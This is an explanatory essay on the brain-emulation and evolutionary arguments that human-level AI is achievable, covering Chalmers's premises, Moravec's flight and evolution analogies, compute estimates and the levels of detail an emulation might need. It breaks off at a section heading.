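# Evolutionary and brain-emulation arguments that human-level AI is achievable

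## What the two arguments try to show

Human-level AI is an artificial system, conscious or not, that is at least as capable as an average human across nearly all cognitive tasks. Two well-known arguments that people can build it start from the fact that human-level intelligence exists in nature. According to the emulation argument, the brain is a machine, engineers will be able to reproduce its workings in a computer, and the result will be human-level AI. According to the evolutionary argument, natural selection produced human intelligence without foresight, so engineers, who have foresight, should be able to produce it too.

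In these arguments, "human-level" is best read as a minimum. David Chalmers (2010), who sets out both arguments as numbered premises in *The Singularity*, counts a system as AI if it is at least as intelligent as an average human. He measures intelligence wholly by behaviour, meaning the outputs a system produces or is disposed to produce. Shulman and Bostrom (2012), who study the evolutionary argument closely in *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?*, require performance that matches or exceeds that of humans in virtually every domain. They doubt that anyone will build a system that exactly matches humans in every domain, except perhaps by copying a brain, because software already outperforms people in many fields.

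### Three meanings of "achievable"

The claim that human-level AI is achievable may mean that no law of nature rules it out, that human engineers can build it with tools and materials they have or could get, or that they will build it soon. Someone can consistently accept the first claim and reject the other two, or accept the second and think the work will take a thousand years.

The existence of the human brain almost establishes that human-level AI is possible. A brain is matter, and it behaves intelligently, so physics permits matter to behave intelligently. Because an artificial system is made rather than grown, the argument must also assume that nothing essential in the brain's workings depends on its having grown. Most people will grant that, and it helps that Chalmers does not require the artificial system to be a computer.

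The claim about engineers needs a further premise about human abilities, because something can exist without people being able to build it. The Sun exists, for example, but no engineer can make a star. In the emulation argument, the premise is that people will be able to model a brain in enough detail. In the evolutionary argument, it is that designers can produce whatever blind selection produced. The claim about timing needs another premise, about how quickly neuroscience, computing or AI research will advance, and the brain's existence is no evidence about that.

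### Birds and aircraft

Supporters of the evolutionary argument often compare AI with flight. In *Today's Computers, Intelligent Machines and Our Future*, the roboticist Hans Moravec (1976) wrote that birds, bats and insects "clearly demonstrated the possibility before our culture mastered it". Once people had mastered flight, he added, they far surpassed biological flight within a few decades. Because several animals are intelligent, he expected engineers to match their intelligence in about the time other technological achievements had taken.

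People who repeat Moravec's comparison with flight tend to leave out one of its premises. He wrote that flight is heartbreakingly difficult without enough power for the weight, as with Samuel Langley's steam-powered aircraft, but that with enough power a shingle will fly. Engineers could refine their wings once they had some bad aeroplanes to learn from. He thought AI researchers in the 1970s were in Langley's position, looking for clever, efficient methods because their computers were far too slow for crude methods that would have worked. So he drew two lessons from birds, that the goal was possible and that researchers lacked raw computing power. The second is a claim about engineering, and he had to argue for it separately.

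The astronomer Simon Newcomb's scepticism about flying machines illustrates the gap. In *Is the Airship Coming?*, published in September 1901, he granted that a model of a bird with the same weight and wing motion would fly, but he still did not expect a useful flying machine. If every dimension of a flyer is doubled, its weight increases eightfold but its wing surface only fourfold, which puts large flyers at a disadvantage. This seemed to fit the fact that the largest flying animal, the condor, weighs much less than a man. Newcomb predicted that the first successful machine would be made by a watchmaker and carry nothing heavier than an insect. A machine that could carry a person would need "some new metal or some new force".

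The Wright brothers flew in December 1903. Some years later, Scientific American's *Atwood and his St. Louis-New York Flight* noted that an authority quoted worldwide had called the heavier-than-air machine a mechanical absurdity.

Newcomb's mistake is a good warning against declaring things impossible, but it doesn't quite vindicate the argument from birds. He had seen that birds leave open the question of materials and engines, and he answered that question wrongly. His scaling law is correct, but lift also rises with the square of airspeed, so a heavy machine with a light, powerful engine can make up for its small wings by flying faster. Petrol engines were becoming light and powerful, which studying birds would not have revealed.

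In one respect, the case for AI is stronger than the case for flight was. The human brain already has the capability in question, whereas no bird carried a load as heavy as a man. Newcomb also warned against concluding from past wonders that nothing is impossible, and he gave the fair counterexample of squaring the circle, which mathematicians attempted for thousands of years before proving that it can't be done. Human-level intelligence is at least not impossible in that way, because human brains already have it.

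However, people chose the comparison with flight after engineers had already caught up with nature, and one success picked in hindsight is little evidence of how often they do. Moravec's own forecast is another reason for caution. He thought that machines might reach human equivalence "perhaps by the next decade", but they did not reach it in the 1980s.

Kokotajlo's *Birds, Brains, Planes, and AI* later used the comparison differently. He argues that the brain's complexity, mystery and efficiency are almost no evidence that advanced AI will be hard to build, because evolution typically makes things complex and efficient even where a simple, wasteful design would work almost as well. This answers one reason for pessimism but doesn't show what the simple design would be.

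### Evolution as a search

Moravec also had an argument for inferring what engineers can build from what exists in nature, and it doesn't depend on aircraft. He held that biological evolution and human technology are essentially the same process. Each involves trying many possibilities, keeping the best, and combining successes from different lines, with limited time and resources. He reasoned that if a device is so hard to design that our technology cannot build it, we should not expect to find it in the living world either, so if we do find it there, designing something equally good cannot be impossibly difficult.

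The idea of evolution as a search is older than his essay. In 1948 the mathematician Alan Turing wrote of a "genetical or evolutionary search" for a combination of genes, with survival value as the criterion; Langdon records the phrase in a bibliography of genetic programming. In this search, mutation and sexual reproduction produce animals that differ slightly from their parents. Some leave more offspring than others, and the next round of variation starts from those. Biologists often picture the possible designs as a landscape in which height stands for reproductive success. Selection moves a population uphill in small steps, with no information about where the peaks are.

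Moravec explained how a search like this can succeed where blind guessing would fail. Suppose a design has 30 parts, each of which can take one of two forms. Testing every combination takes 2<sup>30</sup> trials, about a billion. If the design divides into three assemblies of ten parts that can be evaluated separately, finding the best version of each takes 3 × 2<sup>10</sup> trials, about three thousand, plus a few more to fit them together. The number of trials grows exponentially with the size of a stage but only in proportion to the number of stages. The finished product will probably use more parts and be less efficient than the ideal one. Moravec thought that life had reached a technological civilisation this way, with atoms, amino acids, proteins, cells, organs and animals as the stages.

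Selection can keep a half-finished assembly only if it is already useful. If ten parts do nothing until the other twenty are in place, the search is back to a billion trials. Shulman and Bostrom say that the difficulty of finding intelligence depends on unknown facts about the space of possible algorithms (step-by-step procedures that a computer or a brain could carry out), including how far that space favours gradual improvement. Moravec's principle also leaves out the size of the search and the possibility of luck. An evolved brain shows that a search as large as life on Earth produced a brain at least once. That may have been a fluke, and intelligent creatures would find an evolved brain in their past whether or not it was, because they would not exist otherwise.

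Engineers can also use the idea more directly. An evolutionary algorithm is a computer search that varies candidate solutions, scores them and keeps the better ones. If natural selection is a search for designs, then in principle somebody could run a similar search on a computer, which raises the question of how much computing it would take.

### Units of computation

Researchers answer such questions by counting arithmetic operations. A FLOP, short for floating-point operation, is one arithmetic operation on a computer, such as multiplying two numbers. FLOP measures total work and FLOP/s measures the rate of work per second, so a slow computer can do as much work as a fast one if it runs for longer. Shulman and Bostrom put the fastest supercomputer of their day at about 10<sup>16</sup> FLOP/s, which amounts to roughly 3 × 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP over a year. Older papers, including theirs,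 write FLOPS for the rate, so it helps to check which quantity an author means.

Estimates in this subject often differ so widely that writers compare them in orders of magnitude, or factors of ten. Moravec, for example, compared a computer with the human visual system. The optic nerve has about a million fibres, so he treated an image as a million points. He estimated that the visual cortex is a thousand times as thick as the layer of nerve cells that performs one simple operation on an image, such as picking out edges, and that the eye handles ten images a second. Together these give 10,000 whole-image operations per second. The PDP-10, the standard computer in AI laboratories at the time, needed at least 160 seconds for one, so the ratio is 1.6 million, or about six orders of magnitude. Moravec then took off one order because a computer need not apply every operation to every part of the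 picture.

Each step in that chain is a guess that could be wrong by a factor of several, and the errors multiply, as is normal for the field. Partly for this reason, a disagreement over one order of magnitude matters less than it sounds, though a disagreement over twenty is still serious. Shulman and Bostrom also reported that ordinary computers had recently been gaining an order of magnitude in computing power about every 6.7 years.

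### The larger case, and who holds what

Chalmers uses the two arguments as part of a longer argument for an "intelligence explosion". The statistician I. J. Good suggested in 1965 that a machine better than any human at intellectual work would also be better at designing machines, so each generation could build a more intelligent one. Chalmers sets this out in three steps: there will be human-level AI, then AI more intelligent than any human, then AI as far beyond the most intelligent human as that person is beyond a mouse. The emulation and evolutionary arguments support only the first step, so a reader can accept that step and reject the others.

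Chalmers's first step is the claim that there will be AI "before long, absent defeaters", where "before long" means within centuries. Earlier writers gave nearer dates. Good predicted an ultraintelligent machine by 2000, the science-fiction author Vernor Vinge put greater-than-human intelligence between 2005 and 2030, and the inventor Ray Kurzweil put human-level AI at 2030. Writing in 2010, Chalmers said that he would be surprised to see human-level AI within three decades but gave it a better than even chance before 2100. His arguments don't depend on these estimates, so the objection that human-level AI is fifty years away would not refute his premise even if it were correct.

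In Chalmers's argument, a defeater is anything that prevents intelligent beings from using a capacity they have to create other intelligent systems, such as a nuclear war, a lack of interest or a decision to ban the research. Lacking the capacity is not a defeater, and would make his premise false. If defeaters included everything that could stop AI from arriving, his claim would be close to trivial, because it would amount to saying that AI will come unless something stops it. Chalmers admits that the line between a defeater and a lack of capacity blurs, for example when resources are limited, but says that this matters little for his purposes. It matters more when considering how much computation an artificial rerun of evolution would need. If that is more than any computer people could ever power could perform, it is unclear whether they have a capacity they cannot use or no capacity at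 all.

Moravec was confident in human-level AI because evolution has already produced intelligence. Kurzweil's date for human-level AI rests on an estimate of when people will be able to emulate a whole brain. Chalmers originally offered both arguments, but in *The Singularity: A Reply*, his response to 26 commentaries on his paper, he gave emulation the primary role and evolution a secondary one. He thought the evolutionary argument had become doubtful enough to warrant this change because of worries about the complexity of evolutionary history and about what observers can infer from their own existence. Shulman and Bostrom, who pressed the worry about observers, still conclude that the evolutionary argument should raise our confidence in human-level AI somewhat.

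The philosophers J. R. Lucas and Hubert Dreyfus and the mathematical physicist Roger Penrose deny, on different grounds, that a computing machine can do what human minds do. The philosophers John Searle and Ned Block argue that a perfect emulation might behave just like a person and still have no mind. They could still accept Chalmers's conclusion, because he judges intelligence by behaviour. Arkady Plotnitsky, a scholar of cultural studies who wrote one of the 26 commentaries, doubts both arguments because the brain may be too complex to emulate and evolution too complex to repeat. Either argument is enough for Chalmers's premise if it is sound, so a critic has to defeat both. Even that would not show that human-level AI is impossible, because there are other possible routes to it. Chalmers also lists machine learning, in which a system acquires its abilities from experience, and writing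 a program directly from scratch, though he doubted that the latter would succeed.

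## The argument from brain emulation

Chalmers states the emulation argument as three premises and a conclusion, which run roughly as follows:

1. The human brain is a machine.
2. Before long, people will have the capacity to emulate this machine.
3. If they emulate it, there will be human-level AI.
4. Therefore, absent defeaters, there will be human-level AI before long.

The conclusion follows from the premises because only a defeater could stop people from using a capacity they have. Anyone who rejects the conclusion therefore has to reject at least one of the three premises, and critics have disputed each of them.

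### The brain as a machine

Chalmers defines a machine as a complex system whose parts obey laws and interact in law-governed ways. Every other organ appears to be a machine in this sense, and nothing in biology or physics suggests to him that the brain is an exception. The premise that the brain is a machine doesn't imply that it is digital, follows a program or resembles any device that engineers have built. Someone who rejects the premise would have to hold that something nonmechanical affects what the brain does, as Descartes did in claiming that a nonphysical mind moves the body. Chalmers has some sympathy for the idea that consciousness is nonphysical, but he sees little evidence that it influences behaviour in a way that couldn't be emulated. He doesn't think the matter is entirely settled.

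This modest premise leaves a gap, because a system could obey laws without any computer being able to calculate what it will do. Sandberg and Bostrom's roadmap, *Whole Brain Emulation* (2008), therefore lists computability as a separate assumption, meaning that a computer can calculate the brain's activity, or that whatever it cannot calculate makes no functional difference to behaviour. Chalmers argues that even if the brain relied on a quantum process that no algorithm captures, as Penrose believes, engineers might build the same process into an artificial system. The conclusion would still hold, but the system would be an artificial brain rather than software, so estimates of the necessary computing power would not apply to it.

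### Two reasons to expect an emulation

Emulation has a technical meaning. Sandberg and Bostrom describe a system by its internal state x, a rule f that updates the state at each time step in response to inputs I, and a rule g that turns the state into outputs O:

x(t+1) = f(I, x(t)),  O(t) = g(x(t))

One system simulates another if, given the same inputs and nearly the same starting state, it produces nearly the same outputs. It emulates the other if it also updates its state by the same rule, apart from a relabelling of the states. A whole brain emulation is thus a computer model that reproduces a brain's outputs and also its internal causal dynamics at a chosen level of detail.

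*State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons et al., 2025) shows why the difference matters with the example of a language model trained on someone's diary. The model may convincingly reproduce the writer's style and opinions, but if asked about a childhood memory that the diary omits, it will probably invent one. An emulation of the writer's brain would retrieve the memory or report that it had none. Because an emulation shares the brain's inner workings, there is reason to expect it to behave like a person in situations that nobody has recorded.

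Chalmers's first reason for thinking that people will be able to emulate a brain is that a simulation can follow microphysical processes, the behaviour of the smallest parts of matter, as closely as we like. Any machine consists of such processes, he argues, so a close enough simulation of them will emulate the machine. This argument requires no knowledge of how brains work and applies equally to other organs, such as kidneys.

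Because the argument is so general, it also can't be used to estimate how much computation an emulation would need. Sandberg and Bostrom base their case on a similar principle, the physical Church-Turing thesis, which holds that a Turing machine, an idealised computer with unlimited time and memory, can compute any function that a physical process can compute. They add that even if the thesis is true, it doesn't show that the computation is feasible. For a model that tracks the roughly 10<sup>25</sup> molecules in a brain, they assume 1,000 operations per molecule at each step and 10<sup>15</sup> steps for every second of brain activity, which comes to 10<sup>43</sup> FLOP/s. The fastest computer in 2008 managed about 10<sup>15</sup>, which is 28 orders of magnitude less. Somebody would also have to measure the model's starting state. At the finest level, that of quantum interactions, Sandberg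 and Bostrom suspect that physical limits on scanning may be a worse obstacle than computing.

Chalmers's other reason is an extrapolation from the history of science. Biologists keep getting better at understanding and simulating biological machines, and he sees no limit to this progress. Unlike the appeal to physics, this has some bearing on timing, although progress in a field can slow down or stop short of a goal. Replying to Plotnitsky's worry about the brain's complexity, Chalmers offered a timetable. He thought it more than likely that by 2100 researchers could simulate individual cells, their connections and their plasticity (the connections' capacity to change) very well. He allowed a second century for whatever else matters inside neurons and in the brain's architecture, and a third for the body and its surroundings. He admitted that these "seat-of-the-pants estimates" were not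 science.

Physics suggests that brain emulation is possible in principle, and the record of progress suggests that researchers are getting closer to it. But if an emulation had to track every molecule, researchers could improve their models for all of Chalmers's three centuries and still fall far short. The argument supports the claim that emulation is achievable in practice only if a much coarser description of the brain is good enough.

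### How much detail is enough

The brain's nerve cells, or neurons, send each other brief electrical pulses called spikes and communicate mainly through junctions called synapses. Sandberg and Bostrom distinguish eleven levels of detail at which someone could model a brain, adapting a scheme that workshop participant John Fiala proposed. Each level from the fourth to the ninth includes everything in the level before it.

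| Level | What the model represents |
|---|---|
| 1 | High-level modules that process information |
| 2 | Connections between brain regions |
| 3 | Average activity of groups of neurons |
| 4 | Spikes and the changing states of synapses |
| 5 | Ion channels, currents and voltages within parts of each neuron |
| 6 | Concentrations of neurotransmitters and the products of metabolism |
| 7–9 | Proteins: their amounts, states and locations |
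| 10 | Single molecules |
| 11 | Quantum interactions in and between molecules |

The hope that an intermediate level of detail will be enough rests on scale separation. When parts of a system differ by orders of magnitude in size, energy or speed, the large-scale behaviour may become insensitive to the small-scale details. For example, software that emulates an old computer reproduces the contents of its memory and how its processor changes them. It can usually ignore the electric currents, because the machine's logic doesn't depend on their exact values. Physicists can predict how a laser's light grows and decays without following each atom. Turbulent fluids have no such separation, so nobody can predict their large-scale motion without simulating the small eddies too.

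In the brain, the separation might occur at the synapse, where a simple rule for how signals pass and connections strengthen could replace the detailed chemistry. It might also occur slightly lower, where chemical concentrations could replace individual molecules. Sandberg and Bostrom think it less likely that a model could use whole columns of neurons as its basic units. They cite an experiment in which stimulating individual neurons influenced an animal's sensory decisions, so averaging over neurons is risky. The experiment is not evidence that a model must include everything that happens inside each neuron.

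Sandberg and Bostrom's key assumption is that there is a suitable cut-off in the level of detail an emulation must simulate. They say that proof that no such cut-off exists would show whole brain emulation to be infeasible. They estimate that simulating a network of spiking neurons needs 10<sup>18</sup> FLOP/s and simulating single molecules needs 10<sup>43</sup>, so the computing power required varies by 25 orders of magnitude depending on how much biological detail is necessary.

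Their evidence on that question was mostly expert opinion. In an informal poll at their 2007 workshop in Oxford, the consensus was that emulation would need a level between 4 and 6. Two participants were more hopeful about coarser models, and two thought that early emulations might need level 8 or 9. People who attend a workshop on brain emulation may well be more optimistic than other neuroscientists. Zanichelli and colleagues still called the question central and unresolved in 2025. They listed several features whose importance researchers poorly understand, including particular proteins, the brain's non-neuronal glial cells, and neuromodulators, which are chemicals that alter how neurons respond to one another.

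The philosopher Eric Mandelbaum's scepticism in *Everything and More* (2022) centres on this uncertainty. He concedes that it seems feasible, though extremely difficult, to make a connectome, a map of a nervous system's neurons and the synapses that join them. He thinks the way to emulation is much less clear if chemical details below the level of the wiring also matter. He is partly concerned with whether a copy of the wiring would be conscious, a question that Chalmers's behavioural measure of intelligence sets aside. But how much of the chemistry affects behaviour matters on any measure of intelligence.

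Choosing a level also means trading computing power against understanding. Sandberg and Bostrom point out that basic mechanics is well understood, so a very fine-grained model needs little new theory but enormous computing power. A model built from brain areas would need far less computing power, but researchers would first have to work out what each area computes, which is much of what AI researchers and neuroscientists don't know. Levels 4 to 6 are attractive because neuroscientists might learn how neurons and synapses behave without learning how a brain thinks.

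### What counts as behaving like a brain

Chalmers's third premise, that an emulation would be AI, is partly a matter of definition. Emulating a brain means approximately replicating patterns of human behaviour, and he counts any system that does so as AI. How close the match must be therefore matters, because a model that showed only the electrical rhythms of sleep would still match some of what brains do.

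The argument needs what Sandberg and Bostrom call a species-generic emulation, which produces the full range of human behaviour and can learn whatever people can learn. Their standard for a functional brain emulation is too low. It requires only basic activity typical of the species, such as that of slow-wave sleep or wakefulness, and a model could have the activity of a waking brain and still be unable to add. Their standard for an individual emulation is higher than necessary. It requires the emulation to resemble one particular person's brain more than any other and to keep most of that person's memories and skills, but human-level AI doesn't have to reproduce a particular person. In practice, though, copying an individual may be the easiest way to get a brain that already has adult skills.

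An emulation doesn't have to do exactly what the original brain would have done. Even three connected neurons can behave chaotically, so that tiny initial differences grow until two nearly identical systems diverge. Sandberg and Bostrom ask only that an emulation behave within the range expected of the original under the same noise. They suggest that, because real brains are noisy and still think coherently, a model whose errors are smaller than the brain's own noise would be practically indistinguishable from one of the ways the original might have behaved. Small variations of this kind in a person's behaviour, such as phrasing a sentence differently, don't make the person less intelligent.

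Other errors do more damage. Linssen and Koene (2025), in *Functional Tests Guide Complex "Fidelity" Tradeoffs in Whole-Brain Emulation*, observe that a reconstruction of a fruit fly larva's brain probably missed some synapses, and that such gaps could add up. In an emulated person, they might erase memories. That would be a disaster for someone hoping to survive as an emulation, but it matters less for human-level AI unless skills are lost too. Linssen and Koene propose testing emulations on a wide range of skills and on how closely their neural activity matches the original brain's. They expect it will be hard to combine the results into one measure of fidelity.

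Speed also complicates the definition. Chalmers treats speed and intelligence as separate, so by his standard an emulation might qualify as AI even if it took an hour to produce a second of thought. It could still prove a theorem eventually, but it would fail at conversation and any other task with a time limit. To match people at nearly all cognitive tasks, an emulation has to run at roughly the speed of a brain. It also needs a body and an environment, real or simulated, to have any behaviour. Chalmers accepts that this may take more resources than emulating the brain alone, while Sandberg and Bostrom expect a simulated body to need far less computing than the brain.

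### Copying without a theory

The main attraction of emulation is that it might work even if nobody understands intelligence. *Feasibility of whole brain emulation* (Sandberg, 2013) describes it as copying biological intelligence "without necessarily understanding it". In principle, emulation requires a database of the brain's parts and the local rules by which each part affects its neighbours. Larger patterns should then appear without anyone programming them. For example, one theory is that the mind combines an object's colour and shape through neurons firing in rhythm. If that rhythm results from the properties of neurons and their connections, a correct model of those properties will produce it, even if the model's makers don't know the theory.

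Even Mandelbaum, who doubts that emulation will succeed, recognises the appeal of an approach that appears to require no conceptual breakthrough. Others have argued that people could build a greater intelligence only if they fully understood their own. Chalmers answers that researchers could first build an emulation by brute force, then develop the theory by experimenting on it.

Sandberg and Bostrom accept that people copying a brain would need some theory to decide which data to collect, and some knowledge of how brains work at a larger scale to tell whether a model was working. They also thought that emulation had a well-defined goal, whereas AI researchers had no clear measure of how far they were from success. This advantage is smaller than it looks as long as nobody knows how much detail an emulation needs, because the distance to the goal depends on the level of detail.

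The emulation argument also doesn't depend on how likely evolution was to produce intelligence. Even if human-level intelligence arises on only one planet in a trillion, engineers on that planet can try to copy brains without having to repeat the process that made them or know how much of it was luck. This is why Chalmers could rely mainly on emulation when he came to doubt the argument from evolution.

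### Going beyond human level

Chalmers grants that emulation is less promising as a route to greater-than-human intelligence. He calls a method of making intelligent systems extendible if people can easily improve it to get more intelligent ones. Biological reproduction creates human-level intelligence, but he notes that improving the process doesn't produce more intelligent children. Emulation has the same limitation, because once a model behaves as the original brain would, making it more accurate doesn't make it more intelligent. Engineers could copy an exceptionally able person, but the next step in Chalmers's larger argument requires a system more intelligent than any human.

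They could still run an emulation faster than a brain, or make many copies of it. Mandelbaum uses an existing term, "weak superintelligence", for human-level intelligence that operates much faster than people do. Chalmers thinks speed and numbers alone could give a large advantage over us. He imagines a being that achieves in one second what hundreds of geniuses on the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, achieved in five years. He says its advantage over us would be at least as great as ours over a dog.

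The computing power that emulations need limits how far this can go. Five years is about 160 million seconds, so a hundred emulations would each have to run 160 million times faster than a brain to do five years' work in a second. If each needed 10<sup>18</sup> FLOP/s at normal speed, together they would need more than 10<sup>28</sup> FLOP/s. Smaller speedups would need less and could still be valuable, for example to a research group that wanted to do a decade's thinking in a year.

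Chalmers also suggests that researchers could modify emulated brains to make them more intelligent, or study them to learn how human thought works and then design something better. But to know which changes would help, they would need some of the understanding of the brain that emulation itself doesn't require.

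## The argument from evolution

People can emulate a brain by copying an existing one, without knowing how brains evolved. The evolutionary argument starts from that history. Chalmers expects that engineers who bred an AI by artificial evolution could soon improve the breeding process and get systems more intelligent than people. Emulation doesn't offer the same prospect.

### Moravec's version

Moravec argued from evolution several times between 1976 and 2000, and his reasoning changed over that period. He gave an early version in the essay *The Role of RAW POWER in INTELLIGENCE*, dated 12 May 1976. Moravec pointed out that vertebrates and molluscs both include intelligent species, although both descend from something like a hydra with a simple net of nerves. Intelligence had therefore evolved more than once, under tight limits of time and material. He wrote that these examples "should give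 us great confidence that we can achieve the same in short order".

In the original essay, Moravec described evolution and technology as the same kind of search, but he didn't explain why the success of one should predict the success of the other. When he revised it, he added that explanation, the principle that designing the equal of a naturally evolved thing cannot be impossibly difficult. He also replaced "in short order" with a vaguer timescale, that of other technological accomplishments.

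His remark that we shouldn't expect to find in nature anything our technology cannot build is false if taken literally, because in 1978 no laboratory could build a living cell. "Our technology" must therefore mean whatever technology people eventually develop, and on that reading the principle doesn't indicate how long they will take.

*Comments on "The Role of RAW POWER in INTELLIGENCE" by Hans Moravec* (1976), a page of notes on the May essay, raises other doubts. The notes come from a computer directory with the initials of the AI pioneer John McCarthy, who presumably wrote them. The writer saw no guarantee that the AI ideas of the time would produce human-level intelligence even on computers a billion times as powerful. He also objected to inferring the merits of neural networks from the fact that animals have them, because "not every possibility of design is also a possibility of evolution".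 Selection had to build brains out of cells, through ancestors that could all survive and breed. Engineers don't face that restriction, so they have more designs to choose from, but they still need a way to find the good ones.

In *The Endless Frontier and The Thinking Machine* (1978), Moravec tried to estimate how hard it would be to build human-level AI from the time evolution had taken. He argued that moderate intelligence required no improbable leaps because it had evolved several times. He estimated that 300 million years separated the first neuron from the worm, a similar period separated worms from unintelligent vertebrates, and 300 million more separated those vertebrates from us. Technology had gone from electronic switches in 1920 to electronic computers in 1950, and he expected it to reach semi-intelligent machines by 1980 and, by analogy, truly smart machines by 2010. In 2010,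 Chalmers wrote that nobody had come close to finding the right algorithms. Moravec had chosen the milestones in both series himself, and he had no basis beyond the analogy for expecting the next step in technology to take as long as the last.

He later based his dates on other evidence. In *When will computer hardware match the human brain?* (1998), he estimated the brain's computing power by scaling up from the retina, and predicted that cheap machines would match it in the 2020s. He also used evolution to guide his choice of method. *Robots That Rove* describes the last billion years as a "grand experiment" in how a mobile way of life shapes a species, and recommends mobile robots as the most likely way to solve some of AI's hardest problems.

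In *Robots, Re-Evolving Mind*, Moravec (2000) proposed that engineers follow the same path as evolution. Natural intelligence developed in small steps through a chain of viable animals, so he argued that artificial intelligence could develop through a chain of gradually improving robots. Engineers would not need a great theory and could use the history of vertebrate nervous systems as a guide.

Moravec compared the growth of the largest nervous systems since the Cambrian period with the growth of large computers' memory since about 1940. Wormlike animals had a few hundred neurons more than 570 million years ago, and the first electromechanical computers stored a few hundred bits. After that, computers gained about as much capacity each decade as nervous systems had gained every hundred million years. He concluded that people were re-evolving mind, "in a fashion", at ten million times the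 original speed. But the comparison covers only size. A computer can have a hundred billion bits of memory without running an intelligent program, so the trend is no evidence that engineers will find the right programs.

### Chalmers's version

As a graduate student in the early 1990s, Chalmers already knew Moravec's *Mind Children* (1988), one of the books that Shulman and Bostrom cite for the evolutionary argument. His own version leaves out the animals and the aircraft:

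1. Evolution produced human-level intelligence.
2. If evolution produced human-level intelligence, then we can produce AI before long.
3. Therefore, absent defeaters, there will be AI before long.

The first premise seems to be settled biology, so the argument's strength depends almost entirely on the second. Chalmers supports the second premise by pointing out that evolution needs no intelligence or forethought. If an unintelligent process can produce intelligence, then people should in principle be able to produce it much faster by thinking about what they are doing.

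Chalmers notes that someone could resist the argument by denying that evolution produced intelligence, or by saying that it did so in a way that people can't replicate. They might say that evolution had help from a superintelligent being, depended on some other nonmechanical process, went through an enormously complex history or needed an enormous amount of luck. To deal with these objections, Chalmers adds "mechanically and nonmiraculously" to both premises. The first premise is then that evolution produced human-level intelligence mechanically and nonmiraculously, and the second is that if it did so in that way, we can produce AI before long.

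The added words direct most of the objections at the first premise, though they provide no new evidence. Anyone who thinks God guided evolution now has to reject that premise. The second premise becomes more plausible because it no longer implies that engineers could repeat a miracle.

The first premise becomes less secure, however, because Chalmers expects people who believe in extraordinary luck to reject it, as well as people who believe in miracles. Extraordinary luck doesn't require a miracle. Every mutation in our ancestry could have obeyed the laws of chemistry, and the right ones could still have turned up in the right order by a fantastic coincidence. Fossils and genetics are strong evidence that evolution was mechanical, but it's much harder to tell from them how lucky it was. The premise therefore goes beyond settled biology to include a claim about odds that biologists haven't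 settled, though Chalmers still found it plausible.

The objection about complexity still applies to the second premise. Even if evolution was entirely mechanical and needed no luck, its history might be too long and complicated for people to duplicate. Plotnitsky raised this objection, and Chalmers replied that engineers don't need to re-create the whole history of life, only a process similar enough to produce an intelligent system, perhaps by a quite different route. He admitted that he couldn't rule out that intelligence depends on more complexity than people could replicate within centuries, but said he would be surprised if it did.

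### Two arguments in one

Chalmers's premises leave open how people would produce AI, so Shulman and Bostrom separate two arguments. The argument from problem difficulty is that evolution's success in producing intelligence is evidence that the problem isn't too hard, so engineers will probably solve it by some method. The argument from evolutionary algorithms is that engineers could produce intelligence by running an evolutionary algorithm on a fast enough computer, though this may not be the only way or the easiest.

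Both arguments depend on the idea that evolving intelligence was non-hard, meaning that it would happen fairly reliably on a planet like Earth, without extraordinary luck. Side by side, with slightly simplified wording, they look like this:

| | Problem difficulty | Evolutionary algorithms |
|---|---|---|
| Starting fact | Evolution produced human intelligence. | The same |
| Non-hardness | If evolution produced human intelligence, then doing so is non-hard for evolution. | The same |
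| Link to engineers | If it is non-hard for evolution, then producing human-level AI is not extremely difficult for engineers. | Before long, we will have computers fast enough to match, on a human timescale, all the relevant work that natural selection did in our past, provided that the process was non-hard. |
| From ability to action | If it is not extremely difficult, engineers will probably do it before too long. | No such premise |
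| Conclusion | Engineers will produce human-level AI before long. | Before long, we will be able to produce human-level AI by running evolutionary algorithms. |

Shulman and Bostrom consider it well established that evolution produced human intelligence. Given that fact, the next premise amounts to the claim that evolving human intelligence was non-hard, and both arguments depend on this claim.

The argument from evolutionary algorithms shows at most that people will be able to build human-level AI, while the argument from problem difficulty predicts that engineers will build it. The second argument therefore needs the premise that engineers will probably do whatever isn't extremely difficult, which Shulman and Bostrom are willing to grant. This premise is easier to grant on Chalmers's timescale of centuries than on Moravec's of decades, because a problem that isn't extremely difficult can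 still take a hundred years to solve. The prediction also assumes that engineers will want to build human-level AI and be free to do so, which Chalmers's version covers with the phrase "absent defeaters".

### From evolution's problem to the engineers' problem

The weakest step in the argument from problem difficulty is the inference from "non-hard for evolution" to "not extremely difficult for engineers". If the evolution of intelligence was non-hard, it didn't need extraordinary luck, but it may still have needed an extraordinary amount of work. A river can cut a canyon without luck, for example, but it takes a few million years. Evolution had several billion years and a planet full of organisms. Engineers have far less time and far fewer trials, so they need some advantage to make up the difference.

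Shulman and Bostrom consider why someone might believe that engineers have such an advantage. One reason would be optimism about human problem-solving in general, or about AI researchers' ability to devise clever new methods. Shulman and Bostrom argue that the fact that humans evolved can't support this optimism, because it is evidence of what selection can do, not of what researchers can do. They don't say the optimism is mistaken, but evidence for it has to come from somewhere else, such as the record of AI research or a comparison between engineers' methods and natural selection.

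The argument from evolution has two premises: evolution produced human-level intelligence, and engineers can do what evolution did. If the only support for the second premise is a conviction that AI researchers will find a way, the argument assumes most of what it is meant to prove.

Shulman and Bostrom point out that someone sufficiently confident in AI researchers would expect them to solve even problems that are extremely difficult for blind evolution. The evolutionary argument would then be "otiose", or unnecessary, because that person would expect human-level AI whether or not intelligence was easy to evolve.

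Suppose three people start out thinking intelligence is equally likely to be hard or non-hard to evolve, and then become convinced that it is non-hard. How this changes their expectations about human-level AI depends on what they already thought of engineers' abilities.

| View of engineers | Chance of success if intelligence is non-hard to evolve | Chance of success if it is hard | Overall chance at the start | Gain on learning that it is non-hard |
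|---|---|---|---|---|
| Very confident | 95% | 90% | 92.5% | 2.5 points |
| Undecided | 80% | 20% | 50% | 30 points |
| Very doubtful | 10% | 5% | 7.5% | 2.5 points |

In general, if *p* is the initial probability that intelligence is non-hard to evolve, and *a* and *b* are the chances that engineers succeed in the non-hard and hard cases, then learning that it is non-hard raises the probability of success by (1 − *p*)(*a* − *b*). Evolution is therefore strong evidence only for people who think that engineers' prospects depend heavily on how hard intelligence was to evolve. That view is reasonable, since a smooth path from simple brains to clever ones would probably help human designers as well as selection. But the 80% and 20% figures have to come from a separate judgement about engineers.

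Moravec and Chalmers both give reasons that bear on that judgement. Chalmers appeals to human intelligence and foresight. Moravec notes that people exchange ideas on a massive scale and can predict the outcome of simple situations before trying them, and he credits these techniques with making technology develop orders of magnitude faster than life did. These are real advantages, but both men describe them in general terms. Predicting how a wing will behave helps greatly in designing one, but foresight helps much less in designing a mind if nobody can predict how changing one part of the design will affect its behaviour.

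### Rerunning evolution

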